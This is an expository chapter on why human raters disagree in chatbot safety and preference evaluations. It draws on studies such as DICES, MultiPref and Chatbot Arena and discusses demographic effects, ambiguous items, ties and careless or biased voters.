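Many disagreements between groups of raters reflect differences in both values and knowledge. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. Some of the gap may come from different values, and some from knowledge, if raters who knew less about the history of lynching missed what the chatbot was going along with. An explanatory note would help only with the gap in knowledge.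 The researchers picked this example from 350 conversations, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

Expert ratings don't settle which group of raters is right. Google's trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34%. Only the experts said "unsafe" in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. With about 100 raters per conversation, random error seldom overturns a clear majority, and it wouldn't lean so heavily one way. The experts evidently applied a stricter standard. They also write the rating guidelines, so agreement among them may only reflect those guidelines. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same rating to AI-generated images.

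### The DICES raters

Researchers at Google built the DICES dataset to measure how much safety ratings vary between people. Every rater judged the last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something unsafe within five turns. Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall label "unsafe".

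The researchers aimed for 120 raters in the United States, with ten in each combination of four ethnic groups and three age groups. They recruited 123 and later removed 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men. The remaining 104 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

The raters' ages were less balanced, and the published counts conflict. Aroyo and colleagues list 49 raters from Gen Z and 27 from Gen X or older, while Prabhakaran and colleagues list 34 and 42 for the same 104 people. By the second count, 18 of the 25 White raters were Gen X or older and 13 of the 23 Black raters were Gen Z, so a simple comparison of White and Black raters would partly reflect differences in age.

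Removing bad raters can also remove unusual opinions. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked each suspected rater by hand before excluding anyone, but they would also have suspected people with sincere minority views.

Just over 60% of the remaining labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Agreement was low even among people of the same ethnicity, with alphas from 0.145 to 0.215. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Among ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a ratio significantly different from 1 (1.139). Combining ethnicity with gender produced larger differences:

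| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

To test these ratios, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and counted how often a random group of the same size had a ratio as extreme. All five ratios were significant at the 5% level, but only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for raters overall, but there were only nine White men in the sample. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of AI-generated images,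 where the ratio was 1.03 for Gen Z raters as a whole and 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters.

### Multilevel models

When traits overlap, as age and ethnicity do here, a multilevel model can estimate their effects together:

label = conversation effect + rater effect + group effects + random error

This model extends the earlier equation for strict and lenient raters. The group effects capture the part of a rater's tendency that is associated with age, gender, ethnicity or education, and the rater effect captures the rest. Without a rater effect, the model would count 350 labels from one harsh rater as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that rater's group.

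Homan and colleagues fitted such models to the 350 conversations and 990 others, with 252 raters in the United States and India. Ethnicity and gender alone again had little clear effect. When the two were considered together, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so.

Some groups also appear to respond more strongly to severe content. For Indigenous raters, the models' estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters it rose by only 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. Indigenous raters without a college education appeared 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to say "unsafe", but the 95% interval, 0.79 to 15.71, includes 1,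 which would mean no difference.

Adding combinations of traits barely improved the model's fit. The share of variation explained by the whole model stayed at 60.4%, and the share explained by its group-level terms rose from 28.1% to 29.7%. The age result is harder to use because the paper reports it in opposite directions. In one passage older raters gave fewer "safe" labels, and in another younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

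### Four months later

A bias has to be stable, so it should reappear when the same person rates the same conversation again. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) had 96 raters in the United States and India judge 990 conversations on 24 safety questions and one about comprehensibility. Four months later, the researchers repeated the task with 77 new raters and 19 who had taken part before.

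Eleven of the 19 raters contradicted themselves at least ten times between the two rounds, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions may be few among thousands of answers. But a rater could contradict themselves at most 24,750 times, by changing their answers to all 25 questions about all 990 conversations. The worst rater's answers therefore changed at least 12.9% of the time, which makes them poor evidence of a lasting outlook.

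About a quarter of the conversations in the second round divided raters almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Most evaluations collect only three to five labels per item. If opinion is split 50–50, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, which makes a divisive conversation look like a clear one.

The study also measured how much raters' answers differed from one another, on a scale where 0 means identical. Men differed more among themselves (0.060) than women did (0.037), but among US raters from the larger of the two recruitment platforms, the figures for men and women were almost the same (0.018 and 0.019). The largest figure, 0.123, came from Indian men on the smaller platform, a group of fewer than 12 people. Neither gender nor country alone describes this pattern well, and the high disagreement in that small group could come from carelessness as easily as from varied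 opinions.

### How much group membership explains

A wider survey suggests that most differences between raters lie within groups. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight safety datasets. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average, and by 7.4% for the 990 DICES conversations. Adding cultural zone, a grouping of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, reduced it by a similar amount. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved the model even after demographics were included.

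Traits are even less useful for predicting one person's labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people would label toxic comments on social media. Adding a component for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well. The models already had other labels from each person, which may have captured anything the traits could add. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that training a language model on a person's own labels helped much more than telling it the person's demographics.

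Differences between groups can distort an evaluation even when they explain little of the variance between raters, if all the raters come from one group. For example, if two equally large groups account for 5% of the variance, their averages are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. An evaluator who recruits from only one group will then miss the overall average by about 0.22 standard deviations, however many raters take part.

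Group differences may also matter a lot for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by cultural values and looked for items that a majority in only one group would probably call unsafe. They found this for roughly 10% of items in most datasets, and for 130 of the 990 DICES conversations. These results used a probability threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

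Chance accounts for some of these cases. If raters in both countries were truly split 50–50 on a conversation, the looser rule would still flag it about 30% of the time. But chance alone should divide the flagged conversations about evenly between the two countries. Of the 130 flagged, 107 were unsafe only to the Indian group and 23 only to the American group, so many of them probably reflect a real difference between the groups.

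### Chatbot rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

Raters in DICES judged whether replies were safe. The largest recent study of how groups differ in which chatbot they prefer comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and so has a commercial interest in careful recruitment. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected judgements from 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom. They recruited separately for 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns, and picked a winner or declared a tie.

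The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model, giving each of 28 chatbots a strength that varies with the rater:

strength for this rater = overall strength + (age + ethnicity + politics adjustments) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on about the same scale as a single one. The model estimates all the adjustments at once and pulls poorly supported ones towards zero. It then averages them using census figures, so the published ranking reflects the two countries' populations rather than the people who signed up.

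A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first overall.

Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to rank reliably, so small random changes could move them several places. The 2.8 figure therefore overstates how much age groups disagree. But random changes also affect the results for the other two traits, so the contrast between age and those traits is more convincing than the figure itself.

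The study is less informative about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Ordinary conversations seldom test a chatbot's safety, which is why the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Rater pools can also differ in expertise. MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between replies from six chatbots. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses this dataset to examine what would change if an evaluator hired one pool instead of the other.

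The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a pool's majority label often depends on how the analyst resolves split votes. Jha's main analysis avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 items on which each pool was unanimous. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting "tie" as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, where a benchmark's makers and recruited experts judged the same items, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

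These percentages don't isolate the effect of expertise, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A on some item and 30% prefer B. If two randomly chosen pairs are each unanimous, they will still pick opposite winners 26% of the time. Comparing crowdworkers with other crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% is due to the difference between pools.

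Nevertheless, the six chatbots ranked in the same order whichever pool's labels Jha used, and the same was true in the second dataset. Individual labels can change without affecting a ranking because changes in a chatbot's favour offset changes against it. Jha also found that language-model judges agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts.

### Why a short ranking can hide the difference

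Luck partly explains why the six chatbots kept the same order when crowdworkers replaced experts. Their win rates shifted by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With this many comparisons, sampling error alone would produce shifts of roughly one point, so the two groups of raters do seem to differ.

Two neighbours swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two chatbots' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve centred on zero, then

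P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of swapping. For a gap of 4.3 points, the chance is about 5%.

Longer rankings usually have smaller gaps between neighbouring chatbots. The six chatbots covered about 20 points, and ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would have a 19 or 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be 86%. With 20 chatbots, at least one swap would be almost certain.

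This calculation assumes that the chatbots are evenly spaced, that their shifts follow a bell curve with the same spread as in MultiPref, and that each chatbot shifts independently of the others. The last assumption is doubtful. For example, if experts care less about length than crowdworkers do, two long-winded chatbots will both score lower with experts and keep their order.

Jha supports the method by noting that it gives a 28% chance of a change in ranking among six evenly spaced chatbots, the same rate found by repeatedly resampling the real comparisons. But the real gaps were uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the same formula gives about 60% for those gaps, so the match looks like a coincidence. Resampling items also keeps the raters the same, so it doesn't measure the variation that comes from using different raters. The 0.86 is best read as an illustration of how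 quickly the risk grows, and the change it refers to could be as minor as ninth and tenth place swapping.

### Choosing raters and keeping their labels

The most direct remedy is to recruit raters who resemble the chatbot's intended users. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing age, gender, ethnicity and cultural values, using the country where a rater was born or has lived longest as a proxy for culture. Because most of the variation in ratings is within groups, each group also needs many raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that studies with limited money have more people rate each conversation and give each person fewer conversations.

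An evaluator can't balance a rater pool on every trait. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a pilot in which a very mixed pool labels the same items, which can show which traits matter for the task. In their analysis, ethnicity and gender mattered most for DICES, while age and region mattered most for offensive social media posts. A pilot would need more than nine people per group to give a dependable answer.

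If the mix of raters doesn't match a chatbot's intended users, weighting can correct for this after the votes are collected. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of votes from people under 35 and 45% from everyone else. If 80% of voters are under 35, it wins 57% overall. If only 30% of its intended users are that young, weighting the votes to match gives 49.5%, a narrow loss. The weighted result is less precise because it depends more on the few older voters. With 1,000 votes, the standard error rises from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.5. Weighting also can't represent people whom nobody recruited, and it assumes that the older people who voted resemble those who didn't.

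These corrections require evaluators to record raters' traits, and few do. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic details. Collecting more details makes raters easier to identify, so they should be free to skip questions, and some will. In the combined DICES data, 44 of 252 raters didn't report their ethnicity.

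Keeping every rater's individual labels takes almost no extra effort and lets others study questions that the original team didn't ask. Two of the four preference datasets that Jha considered couldn't be used to compare pools of raters, one because it was published with only combined scores and the other because each conversation had a single rater.

Separate results by group are useful when the groups are large and the evaluator has chosen them in advance. Otherwise, with enough combinations of traits, some small group will stand out by chance. An analyst can reduce this risk with a multilevel model that pulls extreme estimates from small groups towards the average, but ten people still provide little information about their community.

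Even a well-chosen pool of raters can reveal a difference only if the replies differ in ways that raters disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using replies written to express contrasting values, such as religious and secular advice about grief. Preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers instead drew four ordinary replies from one language model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Contrasting replies help show whether groups differ, but they probably exaggerate how often the difference matters in everyday use. To measure that, evaluators should also test the replies that chatbots normally give.

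## Ambiguous items and legitimate disagreement

Raters can disagree even in a balanced pool, because some items have more than one defensible answer. When a user asks "Is coffee good for you?", one chatbot may list the benefits and another may warn about blood pressure. Careful raters of the same age and background can disagree about which reply is better, because they don't know who is asking.

Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and reserves "error" for slips such as a lapse of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and is told "I'm just mad at my agent." A rater who has to label that answer yes or no could defend either choice.

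### Four reasons for a split vote

An even split between two chatbot replies looks the same in the data whatever caused it, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

The request may be underspecified, as in the coffee example. Telling raters about the user's health gives them a shared basis for judgement, while adding raters only shows which guess about the user is most common.

Raters may disagree because the criterion is vague. Suppose a user has failed an exam, and one chatbot offers comfort while the other offers a study plan. When asked which reply is "better", some raters may judge warmth and others practical help. The evaluator should specify which quality to judge, because more detail about the user won't resolve this ambiguity.

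Sometimes two replies are equally good, as when both chatbots name Paris as the capital of France. Raters then need a way to declare a tie, because rewording the question won't make one reply better than the other. In a pilot by Subasic and colleagues, raters could say whether a line was a reasonable continuation of a dialogue, but they struggled to rank two reasonable lines. The researchers concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and lower agreement, so they asked a yes-or-no question instead.

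Raters may disagree because they hold different values. If a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one chatbot may object and another may list some methods. An evaluator can report how many raters preferred each reply. Calling the result a tie would be misleading if hardly any raters think the replies are equally good. Clearer instructions would produce agreement only by telling raters whose values to apply.

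The causes of disagreement can combine. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data, the task and the raters. They note that the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. They also point out that statistical models that assume one true label per item treat all disagreement as a sign of unreliable raters.

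### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two public datasets. One was MultiPref, which Jha used to compare crowdworkers with experts. The other was HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers took the difference between two replies' scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

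The researchers then examined samples of diverging pairs and found ten causes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the chatbot is able to answer | 4% | 4% |
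| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a reply | 14% | 24% |

A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, but the table doesn't quite establish that. Its last row covers errors in the replies, which some raters miss and others forgive, but no row covers careless labelling. Almost any two replies differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a random click could easily be counted in the "length" row. Applying the same categories to pairs on which raters agreed would show whether these differences are more common where raters disagreed.

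### Asking the same rater again

In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, but none involved chatbots. The researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed on. Workers agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time.

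Only the gap of 7.5 points has to come from differences between workers. If all 16 had held the same opinions but been just as inconsistent, they would still have agreed with each other only about 74% of the time. Other tasks can give the opposite result. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two readers marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers annoyed them. On hidden repeats, each reader's judgements of what was annoying matched their own earlier ones far better than the other reader's, which points to a real difference in taste.

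People's preferences between chatbot replies can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were less stable than choices of "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out close calls.

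Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels from the same raters would help separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected that an item is probably subjective if raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. If raters also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. Their test did not confirm this. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and the three groups showed no significant difference in agreement between raters or in raters' agreement with themselves. But the test was weak, because the two researchers often disagreed about the sorting, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

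### Reasons and the spread of labels

Repeating an item can't show whether it is ambiguous or the rater is inattentive, since both make answers change. Written reasons can help distinguish the two. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each label, then checked their own explanations and one another's. If someone later rejects their own explanation, the label was probably an error, while an explanation that passes the check supports a legitimate reading. The researchers found that errors often looked like legitimate variation.

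The reasons people give for their labels can also reveal ambiguity when the labels agree. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which used the same kind of task, people gave the same label for different readings of the text in about 13% of the data. But the reasons people give don't always show what swayed their votes, as the display-speed experiment on compar:IA found.

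The easiest sign of ambiguity to check is the spread of labels an item already has. But a few raters can agree by chance on a divisive item or split on a fairly clear one. If 80% of raters favour one reply, five raters picked at random will split 3–2 about 26% of the time.

Controversial replies also need more ratings. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARC* that the main part of the error in an average rating grows with the standard deviation and shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Suppose one reply gets equal numbers of 3s and 4s, and another gets equal numbers of 1s and 5s, which average 3 although no rater chose 3. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, so the second reply needs 16 times as many ratings for an equally precise average.

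### The meaning of a tie

Separate options for a tie and for two bad replies can show why a rater didn't pick a winner. They also affect agreement figures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same answer 44.0% of the time, but they chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one declared a tie and the other didn't.

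Ranking systems often treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Across 106,000 battles, draws were hardly more common when the chatbots had similar ratings. Even in the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely.

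The question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy and 35% more likely on those it had rated as highly objective. Ratings also predicted votes slightly better when the researchers updated them without using draws. With a Bradley–Terry model, accuracy on votes about search answers rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. However, an evaluator who discards draws loses information about how often the choice of chatbot makes no difference to users.

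Tang and colleagues have a single category for draws, which may combine Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. An evaluator who merges the two can't tell whether both answers were correct or both were useless. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of "both are bad" votes rose and the share of votes for a winner fell, while the share of ties didn't change.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) proposes letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. Suppose 30% of raters think a reply is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 40% could accept either label. If they all have to choose one, the share saying "toxic" could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on which label the last group chooses. Letting raters select both labels would show that 40% accept either.

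However, undecided raters may be uncommon. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels for how two sentences were related, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation in their labels came from people who were each fairly sure of different answers.

### Supplying the user's purpose

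*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) tested the remedy for underspecified requests. GPT-4o first classified 3,580 questions from five evaluation datasets. It labelled 18% as lacking essential information, 19% as asking for an opinion and 76% as allowing many different detailed answers, with some questions in more than one category. Language models then generated follow-up questions and answers to supply what the user had left out. For the coffee question, a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure.

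Three paid raters judged each of 100 items for each of three pairs of chatbots, under three conditions. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were:

| Who saw the purpose | Agreement | GPT-4o wins | Gemini wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 71% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Raters only | 75% | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Raters and chatbots | 76% | 53% | 33% | 14% |

Knowing the purpose raised agreement by about 3 to 9 percentage points for all three pairs of chatbots, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. Agreement here is the average share of raters who gave an item's most common answer. Three raters choosing at random among two replies and a tie would average 63%, so agreement remained modest even when raters knew the purpose.

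The reversal between GPT-4o and Gemini appeared only when the chatbots, as well as the raters, had the purpose and wrote new replies for that user. When only the raters had the purpose, the result hardly changed. The reversal doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because GPT-4o may have been better at adapting its replies.

Raters who knew the purpose mentioned surface features such as style and length less often when they explained their choices. But they had also just checked both replies against every follow-up answer, which may have changed what they paid attention to. A purpose invented by a model also represents only one possible user. The chatbot that gives better coffee advice to someone with high blood pressure may give worse advice to everyone else, so an evaluator would need to try several purposes for each request.

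### Rewriting items and reporting distributions

An evaluator could instead rewrite the request as "Is coffee good for someone with high blood pressure?" That makes the replies easier to judge. But real users often write vague requests, and a good chatbot may respond by asking what they mean. If every request is rewritten to be clear, the evaluation no longer tests that skill.

The natural remedy for a vague criterion is to rewrite it, but the clearer version may still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the contested parts of scoring instructions for language-model judges. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with human raters. The paper recommends using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

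Reporting the distribution of labels doesn't require changing the request or the criterion. Suppose chatbot A gets 60% of the votes against chatbot B. Every item may have split 60–40, or raters may have unanimously preferred A on 60% of items and B on the rest. In the first case, the choice looks like a matter of taste, and in the second, each chatbot is better at different things. Taking the majority vote on each item would give A a win rate of 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. The distribution for each item shows which case applies.

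For this reason, Plank urges researchers to release every rater's labels, even if only for part of a dataset. But the distribution of labels also includes careless ones, and Plank calls separating errors from real variation an important challenge. Someone who has to choose one chatbot still needs a rule for turning the distribution into a decision.

### Whether disagreement exposes bad raters

Researchers often remove raters who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues ran a small study to show why this can fail. They recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They judged the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately, which should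 have made the criteria less vague.

The students still agreed very little. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five qualities, and averaged about 0.06. (The paper appears to print the values multiplied by 100.) Agreement was also low when GPT-3.5 was compared with the much stronger GPT-4o, with kappas from about 0 to 0.20. But if most students preferred GPT-4o, the skewed labels could have lowered kappa for that pair.

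Zhao and colleagues argue that if careful raters disagree this much, low agreement can't show that a rater is careless. Dishonest voters can also hide by asking open-ended questions, because nobody expects agreement on those. A rough calculation supports the first point for questions like these. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.06 means that two careful raters agree 53% of the time, while a random clicker would agree with either of them 50% of the time. Telling 53% from 50% with a margin of two standard errors takes about 1,100 shared items. If careful raters had a kappa of 0.6, they would agree 80% of the time, and it would take only about 11 items. Disagreement is therefore hardly any help in finding bad raters on open-ended items, though it can expose them on clear ones.

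Zhao and colleagues also suggest getting around the problem by comparing each rater's ranking of the chatbots with everyone else's, since people who disagree about individual replies may still agree about which chatbot is better overall. Suppose careful raters prefer the stronger of two chatbots 70% of the time. After 50 votes, the share of votes for the stronger chatbot will typically be within 6 or 7 points of 70% for a careful rater and within about 7 points of 50% for someone clicking at random, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. Comparing two raters item by item would be much less informative, because two careful raters would agree only 58% of the time if their disagreements were unrelated.

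This could work for paid raters who label many items from clearly different chatbots. It is less useful on an open platform such as Chatbot Arena, where early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average. Random votes are also hard to spot when the chatbots are evenly matched, because careful votes also split almost evenly. A sincere voter who likes short answers might have an unusual ranking, while someone promoting one chatbot could vote normally on all the others. An unusual ranking is a good reason to look more closely at a rater, but not enough to justify removing them.

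### Removing workers until they agree

A recent project outside chatbot evaluation shows what can go wrong when agreement determines which workers' labels are kept. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers read tweets tagged with a city and judged how much longer the author would stay there: up to a day, up to 30 days, or more than 30 days. Each tweet started with five labels. A statistical model scored each worker's competence from the pattern of labels, and the researchers removed all the labels of the lowest-scoring worker. They repeated this for each batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6.

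The final alpha averaged 0.68. The researchers discarded about 30% of the labels for failed checks or apparently random clicking, and each tweet had an average of 2.5 labels left after filtering and adjudication. Removing labels from people who click at random clearly improves the data, but the procedure stops only when agreement is high, so the final alpha isn't independent evidence that the remaining labels are right.

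The same procedure can remove careful workers. Suppose six of ten workers understand a question one way and four understand it another way, and all ten label carefully and consistently. On the tweets where the two readings differ, 47% of pairs of workers agree. If the four have the lowest scores, removing three of them raises agreement to 71%, and removing the fourth raises it to 100%.

Something similar may have happened in a comparison by Yu and colleagues, where human labels and language model labels matched on only 36% of tweets. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce 46% agreement, so kappa is about −0.17. On 32% of tweets, the workers' labels indicated that the tweet's author would leave within a day, while the models' labels indicated a stay of more than 30 days.

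The researchers found that some labels on both sides described how long someone stayed at a particular place instead of in the city. One tweet came from someone buying supplies for a church's holiday Bible school. The human label was "up to a day", which fits a visit to the church but probably not the tweeter's stay in the city. If most workers misread the question this way, a worker who read it correctly would look incompetent and might be removed.

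Yu and colleagues also discarded tweets when they couldn't tell whether the writer lived in the city or was visiting. That makes sense for a test that needs one right answer per tweet, but the remaining tweets are clearer than typical ones. A chatbot evaluation that dropped every disputed item would likewise overstate how often people agree about replies.

In this project, later tweets from the same people could have shown where some of them were a day or a month afterwards, which would have tested the labels without relying on agreement. Chatbot evaluators seldom have such a check. They can still remove raters for reasons other than disagreement, such as contradicting themselves on repeated clear items, and publish the ranking with and without them. If the two rankings differ, the removed labels may show whether those raters clicked at random or consistently preferred something the majority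 didn't.

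## Careless, dishonest and machine-written labels

Disagreement with other raters is weak evidence of bad work, since careful raters also disagree about open-ended replies. Evaluators have to look for other signs, which depend on why the rater gave a bad label.

Some raters who want only the pay or free chatbot access don't read the replies, so their labels have little to do with what the replies say. These labels tend to arrive quickly, follow a pattern such as always choosing the left-hand reply, or change when the same item is repeated. A rater who wants a particular chatbot to win may read carefully and vote like anyone else when that chatbot is absent, so the only sign is a bias towards that chatbot. Workers who secretly ask a language model for labels usually want to save effort too, but their labels look careful because they fit the items. These labels also tend to match those of other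 workers who asked similar models.

These labels also distort results in different ways. Random clicks pull every lead towards 50–50, while votes cast to promote a chatbot bias the results in its favour. Copied labels introduce the language model's preferences, and a hundred workers who copy the same model provide little more information than one.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes networks of people who swap tips on getting into paid surveys, and posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. Litman found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money. Such workers may try hard and still be unable to judge an English conversation.

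### Random and biased votes

To see how much bad votes affect rankings, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 chatbots and treated them as correct. They replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranks of three chatbots. In a separate simulation, the replacement votes always favoured the chatbot whose rank was being recalculated.

| Chatbot | Original rank | 5% random | 10% random | 10% biased |
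|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

With 10% random votes, one chatbot rose five places, another fell five and the third didn't move. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places at 5% but rose at 10%, which looks more like luck than a steady effect.

All three chatbots were rare in the data, which makes their ranks easier to change. Together they appeared in less than 10% of the battles, an average of fewer than about 1,800 each. Replacing 180 of 1,800 votes with coin tosses typically shifts a win rate by about 0.5 percentage points, on top of the general pull towards 50%. The win rate already had a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the original ranks were uncertain too. With a hundred times as many votes, the same proportion of coin tosses would typically shift the win rate by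 only about 0.05 points.

Biased votes raised all three chatbots in the rankings, by 4, 11 and 7 places. The paper gives the rise for Llama-2-13b-chat as nine places, but its ranks show a rise of 11, from 39th to 28th. If a tenth of a chatbot's votes always go to it, a chatbot that would win half its battles with unbiased votes will win 55%, however many votes there are.

Both simulations assume the 10% figure. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many voters are careless, and a promoter would need far more votes to reach 10% for a long-established chatbot than for a new one.

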